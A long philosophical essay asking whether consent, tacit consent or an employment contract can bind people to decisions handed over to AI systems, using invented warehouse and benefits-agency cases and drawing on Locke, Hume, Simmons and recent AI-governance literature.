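# Consent, fair play and handing control to AI: what could bind people who never agreed

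## What it would take to bind people who never agreed

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the laws or directives of one's state because they are its laws or directives. Philosophers have argued over who has this duty, and how they come to have it, since at least Plato's *Crito*. In that dialogue Socrates, condemned to death by an Athenian jury in 399 BCE, refuses his friends' offer to smuggle him out of the city. He sketches four reasons: he has lived in Athens so long that he has in effect agreed to its laws; he owes the city his upbringing; escaping would mistreat people he ought not to mistreat; and a city cannot last if private individuals set its verdicts aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces modern theories of consent, membership, fair play and utility back to the *Crito*, and adds that none of them is now widely accepted. John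 Locke based the duty on consent and David Hume on the usefulness of government, while philosophical anarchists deny that anyone has it.

Philosophers developed all of these theories with human rulers in mind. Companies and governments now also delegate to AI, letting it make decisions that a person or body with authority used to make. The people who live under those decisions have mostly had no say in this delegation.

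### Two invented cases

In the first case, the board of a warehouse company puts scheduling, pay and dismissal under an AI system, and the staff learn of it from a memo. In the revocable version, the company keeps its line managers, they can overrule a dismissal, and the board could restore the old arrangement within a few months. In the irreversible version, the managers have left, the system has rebuilt contracts and pay scales around its own forecasts, and every competitor runs the same way, so returning to human management would probably bankrupt the company.

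In the agency case, a government lets an AI system decide benefit claims and later lets it write the rules for them. While the arrangement is revocable, caseworkers stay in their jobs, an official can reverse a refusal, and parliament can repeal the rules by an ordinary vote. In the irreversible version, the state no longer employs anyone who could decide a claim, the rules are so long that only the system can apply them, and turning it off would stop payments to millions of people. Parliament can still vote to end the arrangement but has no way to carry out the vote. A delegation is irreversible in this sense once the people it affects, and their successors, can no longer undo it without more hardship than they could bear, even if there is still an off switch.

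Both cases are fictional, but fairly close to current practice. Mei and Broyde (2025) observe in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that algorithmic systems already allocate welfare and determine people's legal status, and they ask who authorises that power, through which institutions and on what terms.

Neither case depends on the AI going wrong. Each system may do exactly what its principals, the people it acts for, want it to do. If they want to cede control, the warehouse packer and the benefit claimant live with the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen across a whole society. As AI replaces human labour and judgement in the economy, culture and the state, people gradually lose influence over all three, perhaps permanently, without any sudden takeover. Firms that insist on strict human oversight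 fall behind firms that hand control over, and states face similar pressure from rival states, so aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent the loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to scenarios of this kind and traces them to an assumption of uninterrupted technical progress. But one board can cede control of one workforce whether or not the larger forecast comes true. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what gives anyone the right to set and enforce them.

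### Four claims that need separate arguments

Someone who defends either handover could be defending any of these:

1. The delegation is permissible. The board or the government does no wrong by putting the system in charge.
2. The board or the government may enforce it, for instance by docking the pay of an employee who ignores the roster.
3. The people under it have a duty to comply, and would act wrongly by ignoring its decisions even if they could get away with it.
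4. Those people have lost their right to object to the delegation or to reverse it.

It is easy to move from one item on this list to the next without noticing, but a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) helps prevent some of this confusion. On one concept of political authority, a state can be justified in issuing and enforcing directives whether or not anybody has a duty to obey. Authority in the fuller sense is a moral power to place someone under a duty by telling them what to do. A government with this power gives drivers a duty to keep to 55 miles an hour by setting that speed limit.

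Some philosophers take a halfway position, holding that a legitimate state's subjects have a duty not to interfere with it but no duty to obey it. Foreign governments stand in roughly this relation to a legitimate state, since they must leave it alone but need not follow its laws. Similarly, a claimant whom the agency's system turns down may have a duty not to sabotage the payment software but no duty to treat the refusal as settling what she is owed.

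A duty to comply is demanding because it does not depend on the quality of the directive. If the packer comes in at six because her colleagues would otherwise be short-handed, she acts on a reason that would hold without any roster. If the roster has authority, she has a reason to come in at six simply because it schedules her then. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that such a reason displaces some competing reasons, though only within limits. A manager's instruction can displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but it may well not displace her objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. An AI system that takes over a manager's authority can hardly have more of it than the manager had.

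A driver can keep to a speed limit of 55 while campaigning for 65. Complying with a rule doesn't remove the right to contest it, so taking away that right needs a separate argument. The irreversible versions of the two cases need such an argument because they take away people's ability to reverse the handover, whether or not people still have the right to reverse it. If they do still have the right, destroying the means of using it looks like a wrong in itself. Proving that the packer ought to follow the roster on Monday would not justify that.

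Complaints about enforcement and about authority are also distinct in the debate on AI alignment. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider whether leaving an AI's norms to experts might give some people illegitimate authority over others or illegitimately coerce them. They find the complaint about coercion more promising, provided that an AI's alignment can coerce its users. That condition is fairly easy to meet in the two invented cases, because the systems can take away a wage or a benefit.

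### Being entitled to power and being thought entitled

Legitimacy is the moral right to hold and use power over others. Much writing on AI instead uses the word for the public's belief that this right exists. That usage comes from the sociologist Max Weber, and Abiri adopts it openly because even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis if the public did not accept its rule as rightful. Philosophers keep the two meanings apart by calling a state a *de facto* authority when most people obey it because enough of them think it has authority, whether or not they are correct.

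Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, explain why people might believe an institution is entitled to make decisions by software when it isn't. People stop re-examining an institution once it is part of daily life, an effect the two call embeddedness. Automated systems also seem objective, and many are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect them. Volkswagen and Enron passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. So if nobody complains about the agency's system after ten years, that is weak evidence that the government was entitled to install it.

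Legality is a poor guide for a similar reason. A statute may legally oblige claimants to accept the system's rulings, but that doesn't establish a moral obligation. Subjects of a tyranny are legally obliged to pay their taxes, and most theorists would not infer that they have a moral duty to the tyrant. In the company case there is, strictly speaking, no political obligation, because a firm is not a state. The packer's question is whether the firm's directives have authority over her, and a theory built for citizens applies to her only if someone can defend the analogy between a firm and a state.

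### What valid consent requires

If the packer and the claimant had agreed to the handover, much of the difficulty would go away. Consenting, like promising, is an exercise of moral power that changes what a person owes and what others may do to her. Her consent counts only if she gives it voluntarily, intends to give it, and knows what she is agreeing to. She must also have the power to give away the thing in question, so she cannot sign for a colleague. Locke thought this also meant that no one's consent could entitle a government "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects.

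One can also require that the person asking have the authority to ask. When the chair of a meeting proposes a date and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer swinging in to make the same proposal, in which case the members' silence doesn't commit them to anything.

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that automated decisions often meet even the basic tests. People can't consent to a system they have never heard of, and explanations of a complex model may not tell a layperson enough to judge it. They regard the lack of alternatives as the more serious obstacle. A person may have only one provider, as a defendant facing a court's risk-assessment tool does. Or every provider in a sector may use such systems, or the one that doesn't may be too far away. The claimant can apply to only one state. In the irreversible version of the company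 case, the packer can choose between employers, but they all manage her in the same way. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate automated systems of low consequence, and that poor people, who have the fewest alternatives, are the most likely to end up under systems that fail the test.

### The friend who is better with money

Even if the agency's system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, treats like cases alike and gets money to people faster, that doesn't settle who may decide the cases. Stone and Mittelstadt, borrowing a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate who may exercise a power from how they exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency bear on how the power is exercised. Suppose, they say, you are far better with money than a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky investments. You are not entitled to run your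 friend's finances, even though you care about them and would do it well.

The example does not carry over perfectly. A friend's savings are the friend's own business, but someone other than the claimant has to decide who qualifies for a public benefit. Raz and others think that in public matters a better record of reaching the right ends does contribute to legitimacy. Even Steingrüber and Baum, who take the worry about imposed values seriously, write that certainty about the correct norms would be enough to legitimise authority or coercion, though they think nobody has such certainty. By the logic of the friend example, it would not be enough. The example shows only that telling a claimant that a body decides well does not answer her question about why that body, rather than another, decides her case.

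Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good performance can matter in another way. South Africa's apartheid government had no legitimacy, yet it was permissible for it to enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, the agency might be justified in keeping its system running for a time so that people get paid, even though it had no right to install it.

### Has anything new happened?

Perhaps none of this needs a new justification, because the firm could already set rosters and dismiss people, and the agency could already refuse claims. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that broader public participation in AI decisions answers no demand for legitimation and duplicates existing governance structures. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, report the underlying thought that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself,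 because it always belongs to some institution that already has the relevant powers.

This is a strong argument, and ordinary practice supports it. Nobody thought that benefit offices needed a new mandate when they moved from card indexes to databases, or that a manager who may dismiss staff loses that right by consulting a spreadsheet first. An institution that had to seek new authority for each new tool could hardly function. Stone and Mittelstadt accept much of this. They assume that already legitimate powers, such as an employer's legal power to hire and fire, don't have to be justified again, and that many insurers, lenders and recruiters can therefore automate without a new justification.

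They disagree with Himmelreich about what counts as the same power. They say that a change in the parties to a relation, or in the kind of power one holds over the other, creates a new relation that needs its own legitimation, even if it is no more coercive or pervasive than the old one. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. Northpointe, the company behind it, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on scores that made their decisions opaque in a new way.

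Wielinga and Buijsman raise a different objection. Search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms, so no institution held the power beforehand. This counts against Himmelreich's general claim, but it does not apply to the two invented cases, where the firm and the agency already held the power. More relevantly, they note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have developed such systems within their own discretion, without any policy choice by the government. They also concede that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens in this way, although it could still oppress some of them. The wider debate over democratising AI continues, and in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight of the sceptics' common arguments.

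Taken literally, Stone and Mittelstadt's reply is too broad, because it would also cover the spreadsheet, which changed how managers decide. It needs a threshold, which can be built from Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024). A system that applies rules its owners wrote and stays under their effective control is a tool, and the owners hold the power. Once it acts on what it has learned for itself, at a speed and scale beyond their control, the system itself may be exercising power. Lazar also measures power by how much its holder can do to a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people are subject to the same holder.

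On these tests, the revocable company case mostly supports Himmelreich's view, as long as the managers actually overrule the system when it errs. It stops supporting his view if the software's supplier sets the threshold for dismissal, because the packer then answers to a party she never dealt with. The same is true if one supplier's product runs every warehouse in the region and dismissal from one bars her from the others. In the revocable agency case, using the system to decide claims under rules that parliament enacted looks like using the agency's existing power with a new tool. Using it to write the rules does not, because that power used to belong to legislators and the officials answerable to them, and an agency entitled only to apply the rules never had it to pass on.

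The irreversible versions are harder for Himmelreich than either of these. The case for continuity is that the institution is still in charge and has only changed its means, but a board or a parliament that can't take a decision back without unbearable losses is no longer in charge of it. The result is a new relation, which may or may not be legitimate. The board can't defend it by pointing to the old employment contract, nor can the government by pointing to the old statute. Each would need some other reason why the packer or the claimant is bound by the power now over her.

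## Tacit consent: does staying count as agreeing?

Nobody asked the packer whether an AI system should set her shifts, or the claimant whether one should settle her benefits. But the packer still turns up for work and the claimant still files claims, and someone defending the handover could reply that this is agreement enough. Philosophers call this tacit consent, which is real agreement that a person shows by conduct, such as staying or keeping silent, rather than by words. The theory would be convenient for the board and the government, since almost everyone under their systems would already count as having agreed to them.

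### Locke's traveller on the highway

John Locke gave the theory of tacit consent its best-known form in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He holds that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can make them subject to a government. Few people swear allegiance, so he needs a kind of consent that ordinary residents give without saying anything.

Locke finds tacit consent in the use of land. A person who joins a commonwealth brings her land in with her, because it would make no sense to ask a government to protect her property while exempting that property from its laws. The land stays under the government's jurisdiction when it changes hands, and whoever enjoys it afterwards takes it on the condition of obeying. Enjoying any part of the territory therefore counts as tacit consent. Locke's examples include owning an estate for ever, taking a lodging for a week and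 travelling freely on the highway, and he accepts that, in effect, being in the country is enough.

A traveller who tacitly consents owes the laws as much obedience as any subject does, but only until she leaves. A landowner who sells up may likewise join another commonwealth or help to found a new one on free land. Someone who has expressly agreed to join, however, is a member for good, unless the government collapses or formally casts her out. Tacit consent never makes someone a member, and Locke compares the tacit consenter to a guest who finds it convenient to stay with a family for a while and must follow the rules of the house while there.

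On this account, the claimant consents to the agency's system by living in the country, and must obey its rulings until she emigrates. That isn't enough to defend the irreversible version, because a duty that ends when she leaves is a poor basis for an arrangement that gives her nowhere to go. Her consent can't bind later generations either, since Locke denies that parents can bind their children by any agreement. A father can attach conditions to the land he leaves, and a son who wants the land must accept them. But the son can refuse the inheritance, an option that people born under the agency's system won't have.

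The political theorist Hanna Pitkin asked why Locke makes so much of consent if nearly everything a person does amounts to it. Living under the worst tyranny would count as consenting to it. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, replies on Locke's behalf that consent can be necessary for a duty without being sufficient. If you promise a friend half your income and also promise to help him commit a murder, you have made two real promises, and only the promise of money binds you. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave. So even if residence did amount to consent, a permanent surrender of control might be something that consent can't cover. (Locke also thought that legislatures have limits on what they can give away, which is a separate argument.)

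### Silence at a board meeting

Simmons is sure that tacit consent exists but doubts that many citizens have given it. In his example, Chairman Jones tells a company's board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance is mandatory, then asks for objections. By staying silent, the members consent and take on an obligation to Jones to attend.

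Their silence counts because of the setting, and Simmons lists what the setting must provide:

1. The members know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They can tell when that period is over.
4. Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for them.

If Jones had asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, or if they could object only by resigning and forfeiting their benefits, silence would not have counted as consent. But a member who keeps quiet because Jones makes her nervous, or because he might refuse her a lift to the station, has still consented.

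Suppose that, in the revocable version of the agency, where caseworkers are still in their jobs, the government announced the system in a press release and added a line to the claim form saying that software decides claims. The claimant may have read the line, but she was filling in the form to ask for money, and nobody told her that filing it would mean accepting a new decision-maker, so she doesn't know that anyone wants her consent. She can appeal against a refusal, but that disputes one decision and leaves the arrangement in place. She has had no period for objecting to the arrangement itself, and so no closing date. This becomes a bigger problem once the system starts writing rules, because accepting the rules in March doesn't mean accepting the ones that replace them in June. She can easily write to her member of parliament, but that is hardly a recognised way of declining. Even without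 these problems, the argument would fail because her only way to refuse the system is not to claim, which would leave her unable to pay the rent.

A better-run agency could pass this test by writing to each claimant, explaining in plain terms what the system decides, and giving her ninety days to return a card asking for a human caseworker. Asking for one would not cost her any money or make her wait longer. If she understood all this and didn't return the card, her silence would be a fair sign that she consented to the system as the letter described it.

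The agency can make that offer only while it employs people who can decide her claim if she refuses. These staff also keep the delegation revocable, and in the irreversible version they are gone. However the agency words its letter, it can no longer offer her a way to refuse and still be able to live, so it can't treat her silence as consent.

Simmons suspects that Locke confused acts that express consent, given the conventions around them, with acts that only "imply" it in a looser sense. Acts of the second kind may suggest that a person would have agreed if asked, or that she would be foolish not to agree, or they may put her under the same duty that consent would have created. Using public roads might create such a duty, but the duty would then come from fairness or gratitude for benefits received, and it would need a separate defence. Approval isn't consent either, since a claimant may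 be delighted with the new system without ever having agreed to it.

### The sleeping passenger

Long before Simmons, Hume made two objections in *Of the Original Contract* to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. One is that staying counts as consent only if people think their allegiance is a matter of choice. Hume says that people born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to infer from their staying that they have chosen it.

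The other objection is that a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while he slept. The man can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea and drowning, and nobody would say that he accepts that rule by staying on board.

Hume also imagines a usurper who banishes the royal family and rules for ten or a dozen years, with troops so well disciplined that nobody complains. His subjects detest him and stay because they have to. When the former prince returns, they are overjoyed. If staying is consent, they consented to the usurper as much as they now consent to the prince. Residence can't be a good test of consent, because it gives the same result for both rulers.

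The objection about belief gets stronger as a system ages. A packer who remembers her line manager knows that the firm could have kept him. A recruit who arrives ten years later may assume that software sets rosters everywhere and always has, and so never think about accepting or refusing it. This is the embeddedness that Stone and Mittelstadt describe, and on Hume's view it makes people's compliance weaker evidence of consent.

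### When leaving is expensive

Defenders of consent have replies to both objections. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, answers the objection about belief by arguing that a person can consent without intending to. At a port terminal in Barbados, he passed a sign declaring that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to a search. He went in to get to town, not to consent, but he thinks the officers could still have searched him. In his view, a person can consent without even knowing it, so long as she should have known.

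Harry Beran had used a similar argument in 1977. He claimed that adults in states with universal education know that they accept full membership by remaining when they come of age. He said they also know that the state is an association with rules, and that accepting membership of such an association brings a duty to obey its rules. In his view, someone who fails to conclude that they have this duty may be negligent. Simmons objected that Beran merely asserts that ordinary citizens know all this.

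Puryear admits that he would have had a valid complaint if there had been no sign and no other way to know. That matters for AI because someone who came of age before the agency bought its system could hardly have known that staying meant accepting it. A notice that residents accept whatever form of government comes next would be broad enough to cover the change, but it would also cover a coup.

The reply about the hardship of leaving is harder to dismiss. A patient with appendicitis may die without surgery, and her signature on the consent form is still valid. The philosopher Joseph Tussman applied the point to emigration, arguing that people who call membership involuntary because the alternative is less pleasant confuse convenience with necessity. Simmons answers that most people treasure home, family and friends above everything else and can't take them along, so for many people leaving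 would be a disaster, if a small one. He grants that staying might still be voluntary, but argues that a voluntary act isn't a sign of consent when the consequences of dissent are bad enough.

Puryear goes further and argues that staying can be voluntary even for someone who is unable to leave, since most philosophers accept that a free act doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Locke himself gave an example in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes to find a person he has longed to see, and he stays willingly even though he couldn't have left.

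This seems right about the man in the room, and some of Hume's passengers may like the ship. But enjoying the company is different from agreeing to obey whoever locked the door. And because the door is locked, the man's staying doesn't show whether he is happy there or would leave if he could.

The patient and the passenger both face death if they refuse, so how bad the outcome is can't be what separates them. The difference is more likely where the danger came from. The surgeon didn't cause the appendicitis, whereas the passenger would be safe on land if nobody had carried him aboard. The irreversible agency resembles the ship on this test, because the government made refusal ruinous when it let the caseworkers go. The company is harder to classify. Its board made it expensive for the firm to return to human managers, but it didn't force rivals to automate, and an employer who is just one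 of many bad options hasn't coerced anyone. Signing an employment contract may or may not change this.

Some consent theorists admit that people's current options for leaving a state are poor, and propose better ones. In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Beran argues that if a state is to rest on consent, it should let people secede as well as emigrate, and should set aside a dissenters' territory for those who want to belong to no state. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka argues that residence could bind people if everyone started with a fair share of land and other resources, enough to join a society they liked or to live independently.

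Both ideas have small-scale counterparts. The agency could run a human-staffed office, a sort of dissenters' territory, for anyone who prefers it, and a packer with savings or a guaranteed income could afford to turn jobs down. The office would have to stay open even in years when hardly anyone used it, so a government that automated to save money would have an obvious reason to close it.

Other defenders no longer treat residence as consent in itself. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as a lawyer might and treats tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent. On either view, a packer who complained openly would presumably not count as consenting. Both views are fair to her only if she can complain safely, but the system that would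 record her complaint also decides whether she keeps her job.

### Counting the exits

How hard it is for the packer to leave depends partly on how many other employers have delegated management to AI. Suppose a share *d* of them have, and she wants one that hasn't. Offers reach her one at a time and at random, so each comes from an employer with human managers with probability 1 − *d*. Let *E* be the number of offers she should expect to receive, including the one she accepts. She needs at least one, and with probability *d* it comes from an employer that has delegated, in which case she should expect to need *E* more. So *E* = 1 + *dE*, which gives *E* = 1/(1 − *d*).

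| Share of employers that have delegated | Expected number of offers until one from a non-delegating employer | Chance that ten offers include none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 99% | 100 | 90% |
| 100% | no exit | 100% |

If she gets one offer a month, she would expect to search for two months, ten months or a little over eight years. Her expected search grows by half an offer when the share rises from 50% to 60%, and by fifty offers when it rises from 98% to 99%. Each board makes the same decision about its own workforce, but an early board to delegate barely affects her chances of leaving, while the last few remove most of her remaining chances.

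The calculation assumes that offers are independent, that delegating and non-delegating employers are equally likely to make them, that *d* stays fixed while she searches, and that she can tell which employers have delegated. It also assumes that she would accept any job with a human manager. If only one offer in five suits her on pay and distance, regardless of who manages the staff, the expected number of offers rises fivefold, to 50 at 90% and 500 at 99%. She could shorten the search by applying directly to firms that advertise human managers. The search will take longer if those firms are all in another region, and it may never end if *d* keeps rising.

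Staying can therefore be a sign of consent in one year and not in another. Suppose that half of employers still have human managers when the memo arrives. A packer who stays, knowing that she could move within a couple of months, gives some sign that she accepts the system. If she is still there when only 1% of employers have human managers, her staying is very weak evidence that she accepts it. Locke's tacit consent lasts only as long as the enjoyment it comes from, so the board can't rely on what she accepted in the early years.

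The obstacles to voluntary consent that Stone and Mittelstadt describe fit this account. If every provider automates, *d* is 100%, and if there is only one provider, people have no other offers to wait for. If the only alternatives are out of reach, *d* may be fairly low even though a particular family has no alternative it can use, so a figure for the whole market will usually overstate poorer people's freedom to leave.

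States don't send out offers, so the model needs changing. Suppose there are 200 countries, and each one without AI-run benefits has a 5% chance of admitting the claimant. If half have delegated benefits to AI, 100 are left and she is almost certain to get into at least one. At 90% there are 20 left and her chance is about 64%. At 99% there are two left and her chance is about 10%. These figures are invented, and they overstate her chances because they assume that each country decides independently. The illness or poverty that led one country to refuse her would probably count against her in the next. If she gets in, she still has the peasant's problem of language and money. Locke could tell a dissatisfied subject to help start a new commonwealth on unclaimed land, but almost no unclaimed land is left.

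### Asking before the rules change

Chung and Schiff (2025) reach a similar conclusion about Locke in *AI and the Social Contract*. His theory needs a workable right of exit, which they argue "collapses" when people can't take part in society without AI-mediated services such as automated tax filing, digital identity checks or algorithmic welfare. Living somewhere or using a digital service is then not enough to ground authority.

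Where opting out is impractical, they suggest procedures that approximate the conditions for consent. For instance, an AI system for tax compliance could have "deliberative opt-in windows", in which citizens review and challenge new algorithmic rules before major changes take effect. They also require decisions affecting people's rights to be reversible, based on Locke's idea that consent is revocable.

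A window of this kind would supply much of what Simmons asks for, including notice, a period for objections and a closing date. The rest depends on what an objection can achieve. If objectors can stay under the old rules, silence may well count as consent. If officials only have to read the objections, the window is a public consultation. That is worth having, but a citizen who objects and loses hasn't consented, and it is misleading to call the procedure an opt-in if the new rules apply to her anyway. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, holding that people need the practical capacity to understand and shape the arrangements that govern them, and that without it there is only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives".

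Citizens would also have to understand what they were reviewing. Stone and Mittelstadt's argument from opacity covers more than how a model computes its results. To be properly informed, the claimant would arguably also need to know what data the model was trained on, how the agency has connected it to other systems, and what outcomes someone like her can expect. Better documentation would help with much of this. But some models combine millions of interdependent features, and the available explanations either simplify the whole model or cover one result at a time. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that part of the public will never understand such systems well enough to consent meaningfully.

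This requirement may be too strict. Patients consent to general anaesthesia without knowing how it works, and they normally need to know only the main risks and the alternatives. By that standard, the claimant could consent to a system that applies existing rules, even if she doesn't understand its internals, as long as someone reliable told her how often it goes wrong and for whom. But nobody can tell her the risks of rules that the system hasn't written yet, so the later stage of the agency case fails even this lower standard.

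Consent is much easier to infer when people can easily refuse. Suppose a company's AI prescribes acne creams to anyone who would rather not visit a doctor. A patient who dislikes the idea can see a doctor instead, or leave the acne untreated. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. A patient who uses the acne service gives even clearer consent, provided the service tells her plainly what she is signing up for, because she can also leave whenever she likes. If insurers stopped paying for doctors to treat acne, her decision to use the service would be much weaker evidence of consent.

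### Does using a system make it legitimate?

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and businesses, and argue that these systems get their legitimacy from delegation. When we adopt AI for consequential decisions such as credit scoring, hiring or medical diagnosis, "we implicitly transfer legitimacy to these systems" by accepting their outputs as objective, rational and efficient.

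This is partly right as a claim about what people believe, since many people do trust a score more because a computer produced it. But "we" includes both the banks, employers and hospitals that adopt the systems and the applicants and patients who live with the results. Abiri also treats legitimacy as a matter of belief, specifically the belief of the people subject to the power. One of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own examples shows that when the first group adopts a system, the second may not accept it. In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, the British government used an algorithm to award A-level grades, the school-leaving results that universities rely on. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the public outcry forced the government to go back to teachers' assessments.

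As a claim about moral right, it is much weaker. Relying on advice doesn't create a duty to take it. A driver who follows her satnav every day trusts it, but she does nothing wrong by ignoring one of its directions. An employer who adopts a system also can't give it more authority over the staff than the employer had. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede much of this. They describe AI's legitimacy as borrowed and fragile, and say that people delegate their judgement through default acceptance and automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine). They want oversight bodies, audits and ways to contest decisions to support that legitimacy.

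Using a service can be part of real consent when the user chose it, knows its limits and can stop. Someone who picks an automated investment adviser over a human one, and tells it how much it may trade, has given its provider permission to trade that much of her money. But her permission covers only her own account. Even if a million customers like her were happy with their advisers, that would not give the agency's system any right to decide the claim of a woman who never chose it.

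## Does taking a job mean agreeing to be managed by AI?

The board of the warehouse company has a better argument from consent than the government has. The packer applied for her job, read a contract and signed it, whereas nobody chooses the country they are born in. Her signature is express consent, so the board doesn't have to infer consent from her silence. She can also quit, and most people find it much easier to change jobs than to change countries.

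Her contract probably even says that she will follow her manager's reasonable instructions, and it can't list them all in advance. When the AI system sends her a roster, the board can say that the company is only using a right she gave it when she joined.

### Agreeing to a range of tasks

The economist Herbert Simon modelled this kind of agreement in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). Someone who orders a table agrees with the carpenter on a specific product and price. An employer can't say in January which jobs will need doing in June, so the worker instead accepts a wage and lets the employer choose what she does from a range of acts, which Simon calls her area of acceptance. He reasons that she will sign only if she doesn't much mind which of these acts the employer picks, or if the pay makes up for the risk of getting one she dislikes. He adds that she would presumably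 work for less if she trusted the employer to take her interests into account.

In the packer's case, let *w* be what the wage is worth to her and *c* the burden she expects from the tasks in effort, tiredness and lost evenings. She signs if *w* − *c* is more than she would have without the job, which we'll take to be 0 for now. Suppose the wage is worth 100 and she expects a human manager to choose tasks with a burden of 60. She signs and is 40 better off. Then an AI system takes over and chooses tasks at the limit of the same range, with a burden of 110. She is now 10 worse off than if she had no job, and she wouldn't have signed on those terms.

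The human manager left part of the range unused because he couldn't watch forty people at once and had to face them the next morning, but software has neither limitation. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano write in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that algorithmic tools can expand managers' powers well beyond what traditional supervision could sustain. Constant measurement can make work more intense, and employers may raise targets because AI supposedly makes staff more efficient, even when they spend much of their time correcting its mistakes.

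AI management could just as well turn out better for the packer. A company might tell its system to avoid split shifts and early starts, and the packer might then prefer it to a bad-tempered manager. The example shows that two people can sign contracts with the same range and the same wage and get very different jobs, depending on who chooses, but it doesn't show that AI management is worse for workers.

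### Does the range cover a new chooser?

The board will say that the packer's contract is with the company, not with her manager. Strict managers often replace lenient ones, and nobody thinks this cancels the staff's contracts. She could also have worked out the worst case before signing, because the contract set limits on how she could be managed.

This is a good reply when the change is small. If the system chose tasks costing 65, the packer would have little to complain about. The reply is less convincing at 110, because the people who wrote the contract never meant its outer limit to describe an ordinary week. Suppose a householder tells her neighbour to help himself to water from her well, expecting him to use buckets. If he brings a motor pump, he can truthfully say that she set no limit, but she didn't need one for buckets. Employers and workers have likewise left many limits out of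 contracts because human supervisors supplied them. The packer could foresee the risk of a strict manager, but probably not that of a system that finds the most demanding permitted roster for each person every week.

English law has long treated the employer's identity as part of what a worker agrees to. In *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940), the House of Lords held that a court order merging two companies didn't transfer a miner's contract to the new company without his consent. Lord Atkin thought the right to choose whom to serve was the main difference between a servant and a serf. The packer still has the same employer, so the case doesn't help her directly. It is more relevant if the software's supplier sets the threshold for dismissal.

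A board hiring today might argue that new staff accept the risk of AI management because everyone now knows it may be coming. Suppose the packer could not resign, and thought there was a chance *p* that the system would take over as soon as she started. Her expected gain would be 40(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 40 − 50*p*, so she would sign as long as *p* was below 80%. She would have knowingly taken a gamble, and the board could fairly hold her to it. But she can resign, so even if she were certain that the system would arrive in a year, she would sign, have a good year and then leave. The easier it is for her to leave, the weaker her signature is as evidence that she accepts the system.

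### Before the memo and after it

A packer who joined before the memo agreed to a range from which a human would choose. In the memo, the company told her about the system but didn't ask her anything. Staying may count as tacit consent, but only while she could find a human-managed job without much trouble. The company could do better by offering her a new contract, with severance pay if she declines it.

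A recruit who joins later can give much clearer consent. Suppose she learns from the advertisement that software sets shifts and pay and can dismiss staff, and the interviewer explains its limits. She also turns down a slightly lower-paid job at a warehouse with human managers. She has agreed to AI management about as plainly as anyone could. She ought to turn up for her rostered shifts, and the company may dock her pay if she doesn't.

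Even so, she agreed only to the system the interviewer described. If the company later lets the system set pay by predicting who will accept less, the company needs to ask her again. She also agreed only for herself, and she never promised to stop campaigning for the managers' return, so her signature doesn't justify an irreversible handover.

Now suppose that every employer within reach has made the same change, and that being out of work would leave her at −30. She signs for a job worth −10 because it is better than being out of work. She has expressly agreed to the job, the company hasn't coerced her, and it relies on her to turn up, so she probably owes it the shifts it pays her for. But the board can't cite her signature as evidence that she accepts the system, since she would have signed for anything better than −30.

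### Private governments and tuna fish

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson would be suspicious of treating a signed job contract as consent, even in a town with plenty of jobs. In *Private Government* (2017) she argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that most workplaces fit this description. She calls such a government private when the people under it have no say in how it uses its power. She accepts that large firms need managers to direct the work, but objects that workers have so little standing to hold those managers to account.

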